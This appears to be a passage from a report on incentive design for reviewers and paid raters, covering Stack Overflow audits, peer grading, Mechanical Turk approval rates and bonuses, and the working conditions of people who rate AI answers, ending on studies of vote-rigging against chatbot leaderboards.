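The company also began testing reviewers with gold questions, which it calls audits. A reviewer fails by approving a bad post or punishing a good one, according to *do we want to enable the review auditing feature*, a post on the company's mathematics site. By April 2013, the company had extended audits to suggested edits across its network, adding rubbish edits that looked acceptable at first glance, according to *anyone seen a honeypot suggested edit*.

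Reviewers who fail repeatedly lose access to the queues temporarily. Chris S (2014) explains in *Should we game the audit system?* that a fourth failure within 30 days led to a ban, which lasted two days the first time, seven the second and 30 the third. Taryn, a company employee, later announced that a new ban would be twice as long as the last one if it came within 30 days of that ban's end, and half as long otherwise, with a minimum of two days. A reviewer who kept failing soon after each return would be banned for 2, 4, 8 and then 16 days, and the tenth ban would last almost three years.

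### Do the audits work?

Moderators have described robo-reviewers who returned from a ban and began reviewing properly, but these accounts don't show how common that was, whether the accepted edits improved, or how many reviewers just learned to spot the audits. A stronger test would compare sites that introduced audits at different times, using independent judgements of a sample of edits from before and after the audits began.

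There is better evidence that people could recognise the tests. In *Why are review audits so slow?*, a 2014 discussion on Server Fault, a user pointed out that audits took longer to load, so a careless reviewer could keep approving posts until there was a delay, then reject. A moderator, voretaq7 (2014), replied that good posts used as audits had a similar delay, but conceded that a reviewer could wait for a delay before paying attention. Another post, *I know I'm being served an edit review audit when*, describes the same slow loading and nonsense phrases in the title. Liu and colleagues' requirement that gold questions look like all the others is evidently hard to meet.

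Chris S confirmed that skipping an audit had the same effect as passing it, so a reviewer who could recognise audits could skip them all and approve everything else without checking it. Allowing people to skip is still sensible, because it lets them leave unfamiliar subjects to someone else.

Some of the known answers were also doubtful. Chris S reported that reviewers on Server Fault failed more than half of some kinds of audit, and he thought many of the cases could be judged either way. In several queues, the "correct" answer was whatever a moderator had done with the post, so a reviewer who failed may only have disagreed with one moderator.

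The 2014 rule made these errors more serious for people who reviewed a lot, because it counted failures and passes did not cancel them. Suppose a careful reviewer fails 10% of audits because the official answers are wrong. With 20 audits in a month, this reviewer has a 13% chance of failing at least four and being banned. With 40 audits, the chance is 58%.

Audits that use obvious nonsense mainly test attention, but rejecting a bad edit often takes judgement. Shanto and colleagues examined 690 rejected edits and found that 53% made little real improvement and 26% introduced incorrect or harmful changes. A reviewer could reject all the nonsense and still approve edits like these.

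### Who checks the checkers?

Slashdot's meta-moderators could be careless or biased, and so could anyone it appointed to check them. Stack Overflow's audits have the same weakness when they treat one moderator's decision as the correct answer, as do commercial projects that have reviewers check the people who rate AI answers. Adding layers of review solves this only if the platform trusts someone's judgement at the top. The difficulty is making a small amount of that person's work influence everyone else.

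de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, studied this problem in university classes where students marked each other's homework. Part of a student's grade depended on agreeing with the consensus mark. In one class of 83 students, some began to give full marks to everything, which took no effort and produced perfect agreement. Honest students lost marks for noticing mistakes, and by the 13th assignment about 60% of the class was giving full marks throughout.

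The simplest remedy is for the instructor to mark some of the homework and penalise students whose marks differ from the instructor's. If each student marks five pieces and the instructor marks a random 10% of all the pieces, a student has a 41% chance of having at least one mark checked. But in a class of 3,905 students who each submit one piece, the instructor would have to mark about 390.

To reduce this work, de Alfaro and colleagues arrange the students at random in a tree, with the instructor at the top. Each person marks one piece of homework in common with each student directly below them, and the system compares the two marks. If each person checks five others, the instructor marks only five pieces. The five students compared with the instructor have a reason to be accurate, which makes their marks a useful standard for the next 25, and so on. Five levels cover all 3,905 students.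 Everyone has the same job, marking homework, so no separate group has to judge other people's reviews.

The researchers prove that accurate marking is then an equilibrium, so no student gains by changing their marks alone, and that students do better in it than in any other equilibrium. The proof assumes that students want the highest possible grade and that each piece of homework has a true quality. The researchers report that after they added checks of this kind to their grading software, the share of students giving full marks to everything "dropped to less than half", but they had no comparison group. The tree is also not perfectly fair, because a careless student near the top can lower the grades of accurate students below. For AI answers that differ only in style, a tree would spread the taste of whoever was at the top.

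Expert checks can be rarer if the penalty for failing one is larger. If reading an item takes a minute and a reviewer has a 2% chance of an expert check that always detects carelessness, the penalty must be worse than 50 minutes of extra work to deter carelessness. A two-day ban may not be that bad for a volunteer. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), a review of research on student-made teaching material, cites work by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) showing that even random checks can encourage diligence.

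*Mechanical TA 2* (2021), another peer-grading system, makes the expert's check partly independent. A teaching assistant marks the homework using the same criteria as the students and separately grades their reviews. The system picks work to check at random by default, but assistants can also look for cases where reviewers disagree.

Targeted checks find more errors for the same amount of work. Shanto and colleagues trained a model to predict which suggested edits reviewers would reject. The riskiest 14.6% of edits contained 41.7% of the rejected ones, almost three times as many as expected in a random sample of that size. But they measured success by whether past reviewers had rejected an edit, so the model can repeat those reviewers' mistakes. One of its strongest predictors was how often reviewers had accepted the same person's earlier edits, so people with good records would get less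 scrutiny.

*Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content* (Chen, Xu and Whinston, 2009) shows how people could exploit this. In its model of an online forum, some users write useful comments only when they benefit from it. If the site checks people with poor reputations more closely, these users may build up a good reputation and then abuse it, as in Mell's model, so people with good reputations can end up writing worse comments on average than people with poor reputations. When checks are expensive, checking only people with poor reputations can still be the site's best option, because the savings outweigh the occasional abuse.

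Random assignment makes it harder for reviewers to favour their friends, and blind review keeps them from just accepting an earlier decision. Reviewers can still make mistakes, which people can challenge through appeals. On early Slashdot, people complained to CmdrTaco, who wrote that he sometimes revoked a moderator's access but usually disagreed with the complaint and did nothing. Server Fault's official guidance, *review suspensions*, allows suspended reviewers to post publicly with a link to the disputed task and an explanation of their choice. Several successful appeals about the same audit can also reveal errors in the answer key. But people who pass a test by luck or careless checking have no reason to appeal, so appeals mostly reveal where a platform has been too harsh.

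## How do paid crowdworkers respond to approval rates and hidden tests?

Volunteers who fail Stack Overflow's audits lose access to a review queue for a few days. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), workers who displeased a client lost the pay for the task and sometimes access to later work. Experiments on the site suggest that fear of rejection made people work more carefully. It also led them to choose safe clients and simple tasks. Because clients rarely rejected anything, a high approval rate was weak evidence of good work.

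Much of the research on paid crowdworkers comes from MTurk. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026.

### Nineteen approvals for every rejection

An MTurk client could reject finished work, keep it without paying and give no reason. The rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, and many clients admitted only workers with rates above 95%. At that cutoff, a worker needed 19 approvals to make up for one rejection.

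Newcomers had little room for error. Someone with one rejection in their first ten tasks had a rate of 90% and needed ten approvals in a row to reach 95%. A single bad client could also hurt experienced workers. If a worker had 990 approvals from 1,000 tasks and a client then rejected a batch of 50, the worker's rate would fall from 99% to 94.3%, and they would need 150 straight approvals to get back to 95%. Turkopticon, a site where workers rate clients, petitioned for a limit on how many rejections could count towards anyone's rate. It accepted that some workers deserve rejection, but argued that mass rejections were hurting good ones.

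In their first experiment, Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) found that workers with approval rates above the 95% cutoff rarely failed attention checks and gave better data than workers with low rates. Adding attention checks improved the data only among low-rated workers, and only in some cases. A second experiment confirmed this and found that the best data came from high-rated workers who had also completed many tasks. Because these experiments compared different people, they show that the rate helped clients choose workers, but not whether it made anyone more careful.

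The rate was much less useful for telling acceptable workers from excellent ones. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research that found approval rates were often above 97% whatever the quality of the work. This is compatible with Peer's result if clients rejected only a little of the bad work they received. If clients reject one bad piece in ten and accept everything else, a worker who does 10% of tasks badly has an approval rate of 99%, and one who does 40% badly has 96%. Under these conditions, only people who do more than half of their work badly fall below 95%, so a low rate is a serious warning, but someone with a high rate may still do a lot of poor work.

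MTurk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) described two other screens, minimum response times and the "master" qualification, as biased and largely ineffective. Anthropic had used the master qualification to find its first raters. Workers also reported frequently lying on demographic questions. Some may have wanted privacy, but clients who admit only certain groups also give everyone else a reason to lie. A developer who uses these answers to check that its raters represent the public could be badly misled, even if every rating is honest.

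### Why clients approve almost everything

Rejecting work takes effort, and Gaikwad and colleagues report that many clients never rejected even terrible work because they didn't want to deal with the complaints. Clients also had little to gain from an honest rejection, since it mainly helped other clients who might hire the same person later.

Star ratings have the same problem. Horton and Golden (2015) found that average ratings on oDesk, a freelancing site, rose by one star over seven years, only partly because the work improved. In *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), Filippas, Horton and Golden estimated that at least 35% to 45% of the increase in scores in an online marketplace came from raters lowering their standards. The rest could reflect real improvement. The same researchers reported in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that ratings also rose in five marketplaces.

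Their explanation is that giving a bad rating has a downside for the rater, and that what counts as bad depends on how future clients interpret it. Suppose most competent freelancers on a site get four stars out of five. Some clients round a four up to a five, out of kindness or to avoid a complaint. The average rises, so a four starts to look like criticism. Giving a four now does more harm, so the next client who honestly thinks the work deserves one has a stronger reason to round up. This continues until nearly everyone has close to five stars. On Uber, for example, a driver with an average of 4.6 could be at risk of losing access to the app.

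The marketplace in the 2017 paper then introduced a new feedback system, which let the researchers check this account. Raters were candid while the feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. That fits the theory well, because the change affected the consequences of a bad rating but not the work itself. It suggests that a reviewer of AI raters will also mark more generously if a rater could lose their job over a low mark.

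### Making raters live with their ratings

Gaikwad and colleagues tried to give clients a selfish reason to rate workers honestly. In their system, Boomerang, workers with a client's top rating get early access to that client's next tasks, and workers with a low rating have to wait. So a client who overrates a poor worker is likely to get that worker again.

The researchers randomly assigned 35 clients to use either Boomerang or an ordinary three-option rating form. The clients rated workers on three tasks. They then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three workers, and the researchers counted how many of these choices the earlier ratings predicted. A client who gave everyone the same rating would score 3.3 out of 10. The ordinary ratings scored 3.9, so they contained little information about what clients really thought. Boomerang's ratings scored 4.6. Clients using Boomerang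 were also less generous, giving top marks in an average of 8.7 of their 21 ratings, compared with 15.2 on the ordinary form.

The effect also held when workers rated clients. When 42 workers' ratings of clients decided whose tasks appeared first in their feeds, the score rose from 4.5 to 5.6. In another test, the researchers told some clients that workers would be able to see how often they rejected work from people with similar ratings. These clients correctly accepted or rejected work 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, but only 12 clients took part.

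All of these experiments were short, and the labels on the Boomerang form stated what each rating would do. A busy client might forget the consequences after a few weeks. The incentive disappears for anyone who has only one job to offer. It should work better in a long AI project, where a reviewer could be assigned more work from the raters they had approved. Nobody in these experiments worked under that arrangement.

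### Looking for safe work

Workers could protect their approval rate by choosing tasks carefully. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about MTurk's terms of use. (HIT, short for "human intelligence task", was the site's name for a piece of work.) Of these, 437 dealt with rejection. Workers accepted that careless or dishonest work deserved rejection, but they also described rejections caused by broken forms, missing instructions and standards the client had never explained.

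They responded by avoiding new or unfamiliar clients and preferring short, concrete tasks with clear rules for acceptance. A long task meant more unpaid work if the client rejected it. A large batch of short tasks from an unknown client was also risky, because one bad decision could produce dozens of rejections at once. Some workers also aimed their effort at whatever the client could measure. One described using a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another said that workers spent much of their time researching how to avoid unfair rejections.

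The comments can't show how common any of this was. Of the 437 comments about rejection, 303 came from two discussion pages specifically about rejected work, so the total partly reflects what the researchers asked. Experiments give firmer evidence that workers avoid risk. In another part of the Boomerang study, 40 workers had 15 minutes to earn as much as they could. Each received $10 plus a bonus equal to their earnings from accepted tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each client a rejection rate. Workers did 75% of their tasks for clients who rejected 0% to 3% of work, 11% for those who rejected 10% to 20%, and 14% for those who rejected 40% to 60%. Workers who ignored the rates would have spread their tasks much more evenly.

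The same thing happened on the real market. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) describes an experiment in which employers with good reputations attracted work at twice the rate of those with bad ones. The quality of the work was the same, so a bad reputation mainly caused delays for the employer. A worker who dealt only with good employers also earned 40% more.

In AI rating, cautious workers would probably avoid ambiguous requests, long documents and unfamiliar subjects. The people who accept such tasks may care less about their approval rate or have too few other offers to be selective. Paying more for difficult comparisons would attract more people, but it wouldn't remove the risk to their scores.

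McInnis and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce that risk. A survey could end as soon as someone fails an attention check, so that they can return the task without a rejection on their record. Workers could get a chance to correct honest mistakes. They could also have a button for reporting faults, so that the client finds out before hundreds of people have done a broken task. People would probably use such a button, since 36 workers emailed the researchers within minutes when a bug was accidentally introduced into their own study. The researchers didn't test the other ideas, and ending a task immediately would let cheats see which question was the test.

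### Can bonuses buy better work?

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating workers. Four of them tied pay to performance by either rewarding good work or penalizing bad work, with quality judged either against an objective standard or by agreement with other workers. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that, of these four, only the penalty for disagreeing with other workers produced results significantly different from the control group's.

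That result is easy to overinterpret. If none of the four schemes had an effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The bonus was also only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. A penalty for disagreement can encourage accuracy when most workers are trying to find the same right answer, but on questions of taste it could just encourage strategic conformity.

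Ho and colleagues ran larger experiments to find out when bonuses help. In the first, 1,000 workers each received 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who were offered no bonus. Giving workers the extra dollar unconditionally produced the same improvement, but the conditional bonus was cheaper. Fewer than half of the workers earned it, so the average total payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50.

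The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more errors found. Targets of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, although the gain at 25% was not quite statistically significant. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

Bonuses did nothing for some kinds of work:

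| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus for good work help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, by 0.42 errors per extra minute | Yes, by 1.3 errors out of 20 |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per extra minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear link | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No clear link | No significant effect |

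On handwriting, workers without a bonus were already 95.2% accurate, which left little room to improve. On speech, accuracy was only 75.4% without a bonus, but offering one still didn't raise it, probably because most people had already understood as much as they could. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when extra effort produces better work. They recommend a pilot in which a client pays a few workers a flat rate and checks whether those who spend longer do better. For AI answers, this pilot might well support a bonus for checking facts or finding errors in code, but not for choosing the more pleasant of two poems.

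Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, also found that the amount and structure of pay substantially affected MTurk workers' performance. But a bonus that improves work in an experiment could still make a job less attractive. Workers in the 2023 survey preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay they might not receive.

### What fear of rejection adds

Ho and colleagues also tested whether workers saw flat pay as conditional, since a client could always reject their work. They guaranteed some proofreaders their pay if they found at least one error. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of errors found by 1.5. Worry about rejection therefore seems to have improved the work about as much as tripling the pay from 50 cents to $1.50.

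Part of that effect may have come from the instructions, since telling people that one error is enough suggests that the client doesn't expect much. Another result from the same study supports this explanation. Workers who could earn a bonus for finding five errors found 1.9 fewer than workers whose target was 25% of the errors that others found. The two targets were practically the same, since 25% of 20 is five, but the second group didn't know how many errors there were. The group with the fixed target read just as far through the article, so they seem to have read less carefully.

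A platform that publishes its exact cutoff might therefore get work that only just meets it. But a vague cutoff can also deter workers, since unclear standards were one of the main reasons workers stayed away in McInnis's study. Ho's experiment measured the benefit of uncertainty but not how many people it would have put off, because the proofreaders learned the rules after they had accepted the task.

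### Why hidden tests stop working

Gold questions are good at catching people who guess. Suppose a worker must answer at least eight out of ten gold questions correctly, and each question has two possible answers. Someone who guesses every time has about a 5% chance of passing, while a careful worker who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. Someone who works carefully on half of the tasks and guesses on the rest has a 38% chance. Longer tests would separate these groups better, but the client pays for every gold question and learns nothing new about the material.

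All of this assumes the worker treats the gold questions like any other task. Someone who can recognise them can work carefully on those ten, guess on everything else, and still pass 93% of the time. Good gold questions are expensive to write, so clients reuse them, and regular workers see them again. Standard attention checks are even easier to recognise because they often tell people to choose a particular option, which ordinary questions never do. McInnis and colleagues note that workers who share information can also defeat such checks.

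Peer and colleagues found that high-rated workers who had completed many tasks gave the best data, but these workers have also seen the most tests. A client who selects for experience may therefore get more careful workers but lose much of the ability to tell whether they are being careful. Peer and colleagues also found that attention checks added nothing for high-rated workers. These workers could already have been paying attention, or some could have learned to spot the checks. Their better data on other measures makes the second explanation less likely to be the main one.

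Hidden tests also can't improve work that is limited by ability, such as understanding an unfamiliar accent. In Ho's speech experiment, workers knew that the researchers would compare five of their ten clips with correct transcripts, but not which five, and that a dollar depended on the result. They did no better than workers who faced no test. Dismissing the people who failed would have removed some who were trying as hard as they could, though that may be reasonable for a platform that needs accurate transcripts.

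Good workers can also fail these tests through trivial mistakes. An attention check takes time, and a careful person may misread one that has nothing to do with the real task. If the client rejects the whole submission for it, the worker loses the pay and needs another 19 approvals to offset the rejection in their approval rate.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

A worker can now hand the whole task to a language model. A Ukrainian news report, *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (Сизов, 2026), cites a 2023 analysis estimating that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used language models to do their tasks. That estimate came from a text summarisation job, where a chatbot saves a lot of writing. The share could be quite different among workers who only click on the better of two answers. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, which makes them more tempting to use and their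 output harder to recognise.

Approval rates are a poor defence against workers using chatbots. A worker's rate falls only when a client rejects something, and a client who can't tell that a chatbot wrote a fluent, competent answer has no reason to reject it. The rate also reflects years of old work, so someone with 10,000 approved tasks could start using a chatbot for everything tomorrow and keep the same rate. Attention checks are no better, because a chatbot given the whole page will also get the check, and will follow its instructions more reliably than a tired person would.

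Scoring workers on agreement could even reward those who use AI. Suppose honest raters split 60 to 40 between answers A and B, and 40% of all raters ask the same chatbot, which always picks A. A chatbot user then agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 76% of the time, because all the other chatbot users and 60% of the honest raters also pick A. An honest rater agrees with a colleague only 55% of the time on average. If the chatbot always picks B instead, its users agree with a colleague 64% of the time, and honest raters 47%. In either case, a platform that removed the raters who disagreed most would remove honest raters first and keep those who submit the chatbot's answers.

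Gold questions could still catch some of these workers if the questions contained errors that current models miss but careful people notice. Such questions are getting harder to find, and they would go out of date whenever a better model appeared. They would also not catch anyone who used a chatbot for routine comparisons and read the strange ones personally.

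## What has been seen among people who rate AI answers for a living?

People who rate AI answers for a living have described rushing to beat timers, using chatbots to do their work, working under other people's accounts and choosing bad answers on purpose. There is much less evidence that they change honest judgements to protect their scores. Most of these reports come from journalists, a trade union and leaked documents, which can show that something happens but rarely how often.

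### What a rater's record can lead to

The best-documented platform is Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), AI agents check each piece of work against the project's rules, and human experts review the difficult cases. Other software estimates the likelihood that a language model wrote a response, and looks for unusual behaviour. Scale also uses each person's background and earlier work on Outlier to predict how well they will do on a project. Someone with a computer science degree might start on basic coding tasks and get harder ones as their record grows.

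People who consistently do good work can join the Oracle Program, which Scale AI says gives them priority projects and extra support. Outlier also advertises "quality-based rewards", and raters can unlock new projects by taking skill tests, according to Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors*. None of these descriptions includes the score a rater needs to qualify.

Raters can be penalized for a bad record. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". On some projects, Outlier captures an image of the rater's screen about once a minute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an August 2026 company notice warning that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld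 pay, in severe cases after a single image.

These rules give raters good reason to care about their records, but they don't show how raters respond. The AI judges also give strategic raters something new to conform to. Scale tunes the judges to match human standards, so a rater who tried to score well with them would indirectly be guessing what Scale's experts prefer. The company reports that AI laboratories accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That suggests the laboratories are satisfied, but they might accept labels from raters who imitate the experts just as easily as honest ones.

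### Changing an answer to satisfy someone else

The most direct account of raters changing their answers comes from the Guardian's September 2025 report on people who rate Google's AI. One of them said that the more domineering rater made the other change answers in meetings to settle disagreements. This is conformity, but it is strategic only if the rater gave in to protect a score, and they may have just wanted to end the meeting.

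Either way, the records could show agreement where two raters had disagreed, and anyone who later checked their agreement rate would find nothing wrong. Google could preserve the disagreement by keeping each rater's first answer as well as the one they agreed on in the meeting.

Google disputes that its raters have this kind of influence. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a spokesperson said that ratings help the company measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Ratings could still have an indirect effect if Google uses them to decide which version of a system to release. Biased ratings could then lead it to choose the wrong version, even if no model was trained on them.

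Other evidence shows only that raters were under pressure to conform. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that represents some of Google's raters, quotes a former Outlier worker who said that the company treated subjective projects as objective. A reviewer without expertise in business had marked down an answer by this worker, whose field was business. When people appealed, managers often told them that it was "a numbers game" and that they should do more good work to raise their average. The worker didn't describe changing any judgements, but someone who hears this advice may well conclude that guessing what reviewers want is easier than arguing with them.

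Another worker, at Google's contractor GlobalLogic, said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover many of the AI responses they saw. It isn't clear from the report how GlobalLogic measured accuracy. If it meant agreement with a reviewer, the target would be very hard to meet honestly on matters of taste. Even a rater who agreed with the reviewer 90% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of matching the reviewer on at least 97 of 100 answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with one another far less than 90% of the time.

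Most raters don't seem to know exactly how to stay in good standing. In the survey behind the report, 50% of respondents called the standards somewhat unclear, and another 36% very unclear. Unclear standards are harder to game precisely, but they could lead raters to repeat whatever kind of answer a reviewer last approved.

### Racing the timer

There is better evidence that time limits affect how people rate. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had an expected time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limits, and 33% did so every week.

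The percentages may not apply to AI raters in general. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The sample also included content moderators, writers and people who rate search results. But workers at several companies described the same problem in detail. A worker at the contractor Telus had five minutes to check videos that could be three hours long, and said any extra time was unpaid.

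Interviews with more than 50 data workers on four continents by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, support these accounts. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, people at Outlier say their rate drops once they exceed the normal time for a task. On some projects, they earn nothing if they still haven't finished when the extra time runs out. One American teacher fixed the first of two problems the system had flagged, couldn't find the second, and faced losing all the pay for that task.

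Pay alone can explain much of this rushing. At the union survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who is paid for five minutes but spends ten reading two long answers properly earns only $7.50 an hour. Raters who need the money therefore have a reason to skim, whether or not the platform scores them.

Some raters also rush to protect their standing. One contractor on Google projects called the expected time "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs, and wondered whether they were in the middle of the pack or ahead of it. Another recalled a manager warning raters that they would lose their jobs if they didn't get their times down. This is strategic rating in the broad sense that people change how they judge content to keep a good record. But because the record measures speed, they probably read less carefully rather than deliberately move towards the majority's opinion.

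Skipping could also leave developers with too few ratings of long or technical answers, much as Community Notes gets fewer ratings on claims that are hard to verify. Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily choose their own tasks from a dashboard, which may give them even more room to be selective, though nobody has shown that they avoid the hard tasks.

Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers that they lacked the expertise to judge. It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This reduces skipping, but a fluent answer with a serious medical error may now get a good rating from someone who could judge only the writing.

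The survey also suggests that some raters may not want to be promoted. One worker with a PhD said that many colleagues had been promised raises but were among the first to lose their jobs, and that promotion "became a curse". A privilege threshold can't motivate raters much if they expect to lose the privilege soon after earning it.

### Handing the work to a chatbot

Some raters use AI to save time. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One contractor said that companies dismiss people for using AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

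Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The interviews, documents and company statement show that people use AI and lose work for it, but not what share of raters do it or how much of their output reaches OpenAI's models.

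Using a chatbot in this way is shirking, and it is also fraud when the rater presents the result as their own judgement. The contractor who admitted it said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Nothing in this account suggests that they were trying to raise a score. A rater could use a chatbot for that purpose, particularly where an AI judge checks the work, but Cox's interviews don't show anyone doing so.

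Contractors who review other people's work are told to look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion as signs of AI use. They must not tell raters why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy protects the test in the same way as keeping gold questions secret, but it also makes it hard for an honest rater to answer an accusation or know what to change.

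Even fairly accurate reviewers could accuse many innocent people. Suppose 5% of 10,000 raters use AI. If reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly accuse 2% of everyone else, they will accuse 400 people who used AI and 190 who didn't, so almost a third of the accused will be innocent. The instructions reduce this risk somewhat by telling reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. But an honest rater who fears an accusation might still work more slowly than necessary or make their comments less polished.

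Companies disagree about using software to detect AI-written work. The instructions for OpenAI's contractors ban all AI detection tools as unreliable, whereas Scale includes an estimate of AI authorship in its checks. Neither approach is much use when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers, because there is no writing to analyse. Reviewers would have to rely on timing, any written explanation or a record of the rater's screen.

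Checks on an earlier Google project failed to stop people submitting spam. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by *Inc.*, based on Scale's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, people submitted gibberish, false information and ChatGPT text to a programme that was supposed to use experts. Former contractors said many of the spammers still got paid. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

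This was fraud for money, and reputation had little to do with it, because a spammer who gets paid anyway doesn't need a good score. If the former contractors are right, the project suffered because its checks had too little effect on who kept working, not because raters worried too much about passing those checks.

### Accounts that change hands

A score can also describe the wrong person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in verified accounts on AI training platforms. Pay often depends on where the account holder lives, so someone in a low-wage country can earn more by using the account of someone in Europe or North America. The two share the income. One Kenyan worker told the reporters that the Canadian owner of an account he used let him keep half.

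The reporters saw many offers and spoke to several people who said they worked this way, but they couldn't measure the size of the trade. Some of the sellers were frauds. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 and received only a demand for another $50. Sellers' claims about how many accounts they control are therefore weak evidence.

Outlier didn't directly answer AlgorithmWatch's questions about whether it could be sure who was doing the work. In a statement, it said that every contributor must pass an identity check, that it uses several layers of fraud detection, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. Some people in the trade supported part of this, including one who complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

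Account sharing is fraud against the platform, but the ratings may still be careful and honest. The worker on the Canadian account said that quality mattered most, because poor work gets accounts suspended. He had a reputation to protect, even though it was in someone else's name. In this respect, the trade in accounts is better evidence that a good record is valuable than that ratings are dishonest.

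An account's record becomes less reliable when someone else takes over the account. Suppose an account has completed 500 scored tasks with 95% accuracy, and its new user gets only 60% right. If the platform uses a lifetime average, the account will stay above an 85% cutoff for about 200 more tasks. If it counts only the latest 50 tasks, the account will fall below the cutoff after about 15. Accuracy tests wouldn't be enough for a developer who wants Canadian opinions, because a careful Kenyan rater could pass every test and still not supply them.

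Blocking whole countries could make the trade worse. According to Landymore, Scale called for excluding or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela in its memos on the Google project. An honest rater in one of these countries would have no legitimate way to do the work, and so a stronger reason to borrow an account from someone elsewhere.

Repeated identity checks are a more precise response, but they have brought Scale into a legal dispute. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the company in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses Scale of invasive tracking and of making workers go through biometric checks to earn money. Some workers also allege they asked for their personal data and got no reply, according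 to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. It also said that contributors start the screen recording themselves. They can refuse, but Popular AI points out that they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. No regulator has made findings against the company.

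The complaints are about privacy and don't show that anyone has rated strategically. They matter here because monitoring gives raters more to lose. In the union survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those weren't paid during the suspension. (The report also calls the 31% "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is wrong.) One former Outlier worker lost access for three months and got it back only when a manager intervened. Someone who has been suspended may become more careful, more conformist or both, and the survey can't show which.

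### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

One of Cox's sources, a contractor who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose the worst response to damage the models' training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

Those doubts are reasonable if the other raters are honest. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 4% of all raters are saboteurs who always choose B. A's share falls from 70% to about 67%, and the gap between the fitted rewards shrinks from 0.85 to 0.72. Saboteurs would have to make up almost 29% of raters for B to win. But one prolific person can supply a large share of the ratings in a small project, and if only the saboteur rates a comparison, no honest label offsets the false one.

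This is one anonymous person's account, so it shows that sabotage is possible, not that it is common. It also doesn't fit the theory that people misreport to improve their reputations. A score that could detect deliberate mistakes would discourage this contractor, and someone worried about their score would not have chosen the worst answers.

People may also misreport to help or harm a particular AI model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, volunteers compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that without suitable defences, about a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds could be enough, a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.7 million earlier votes in the record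 it used.

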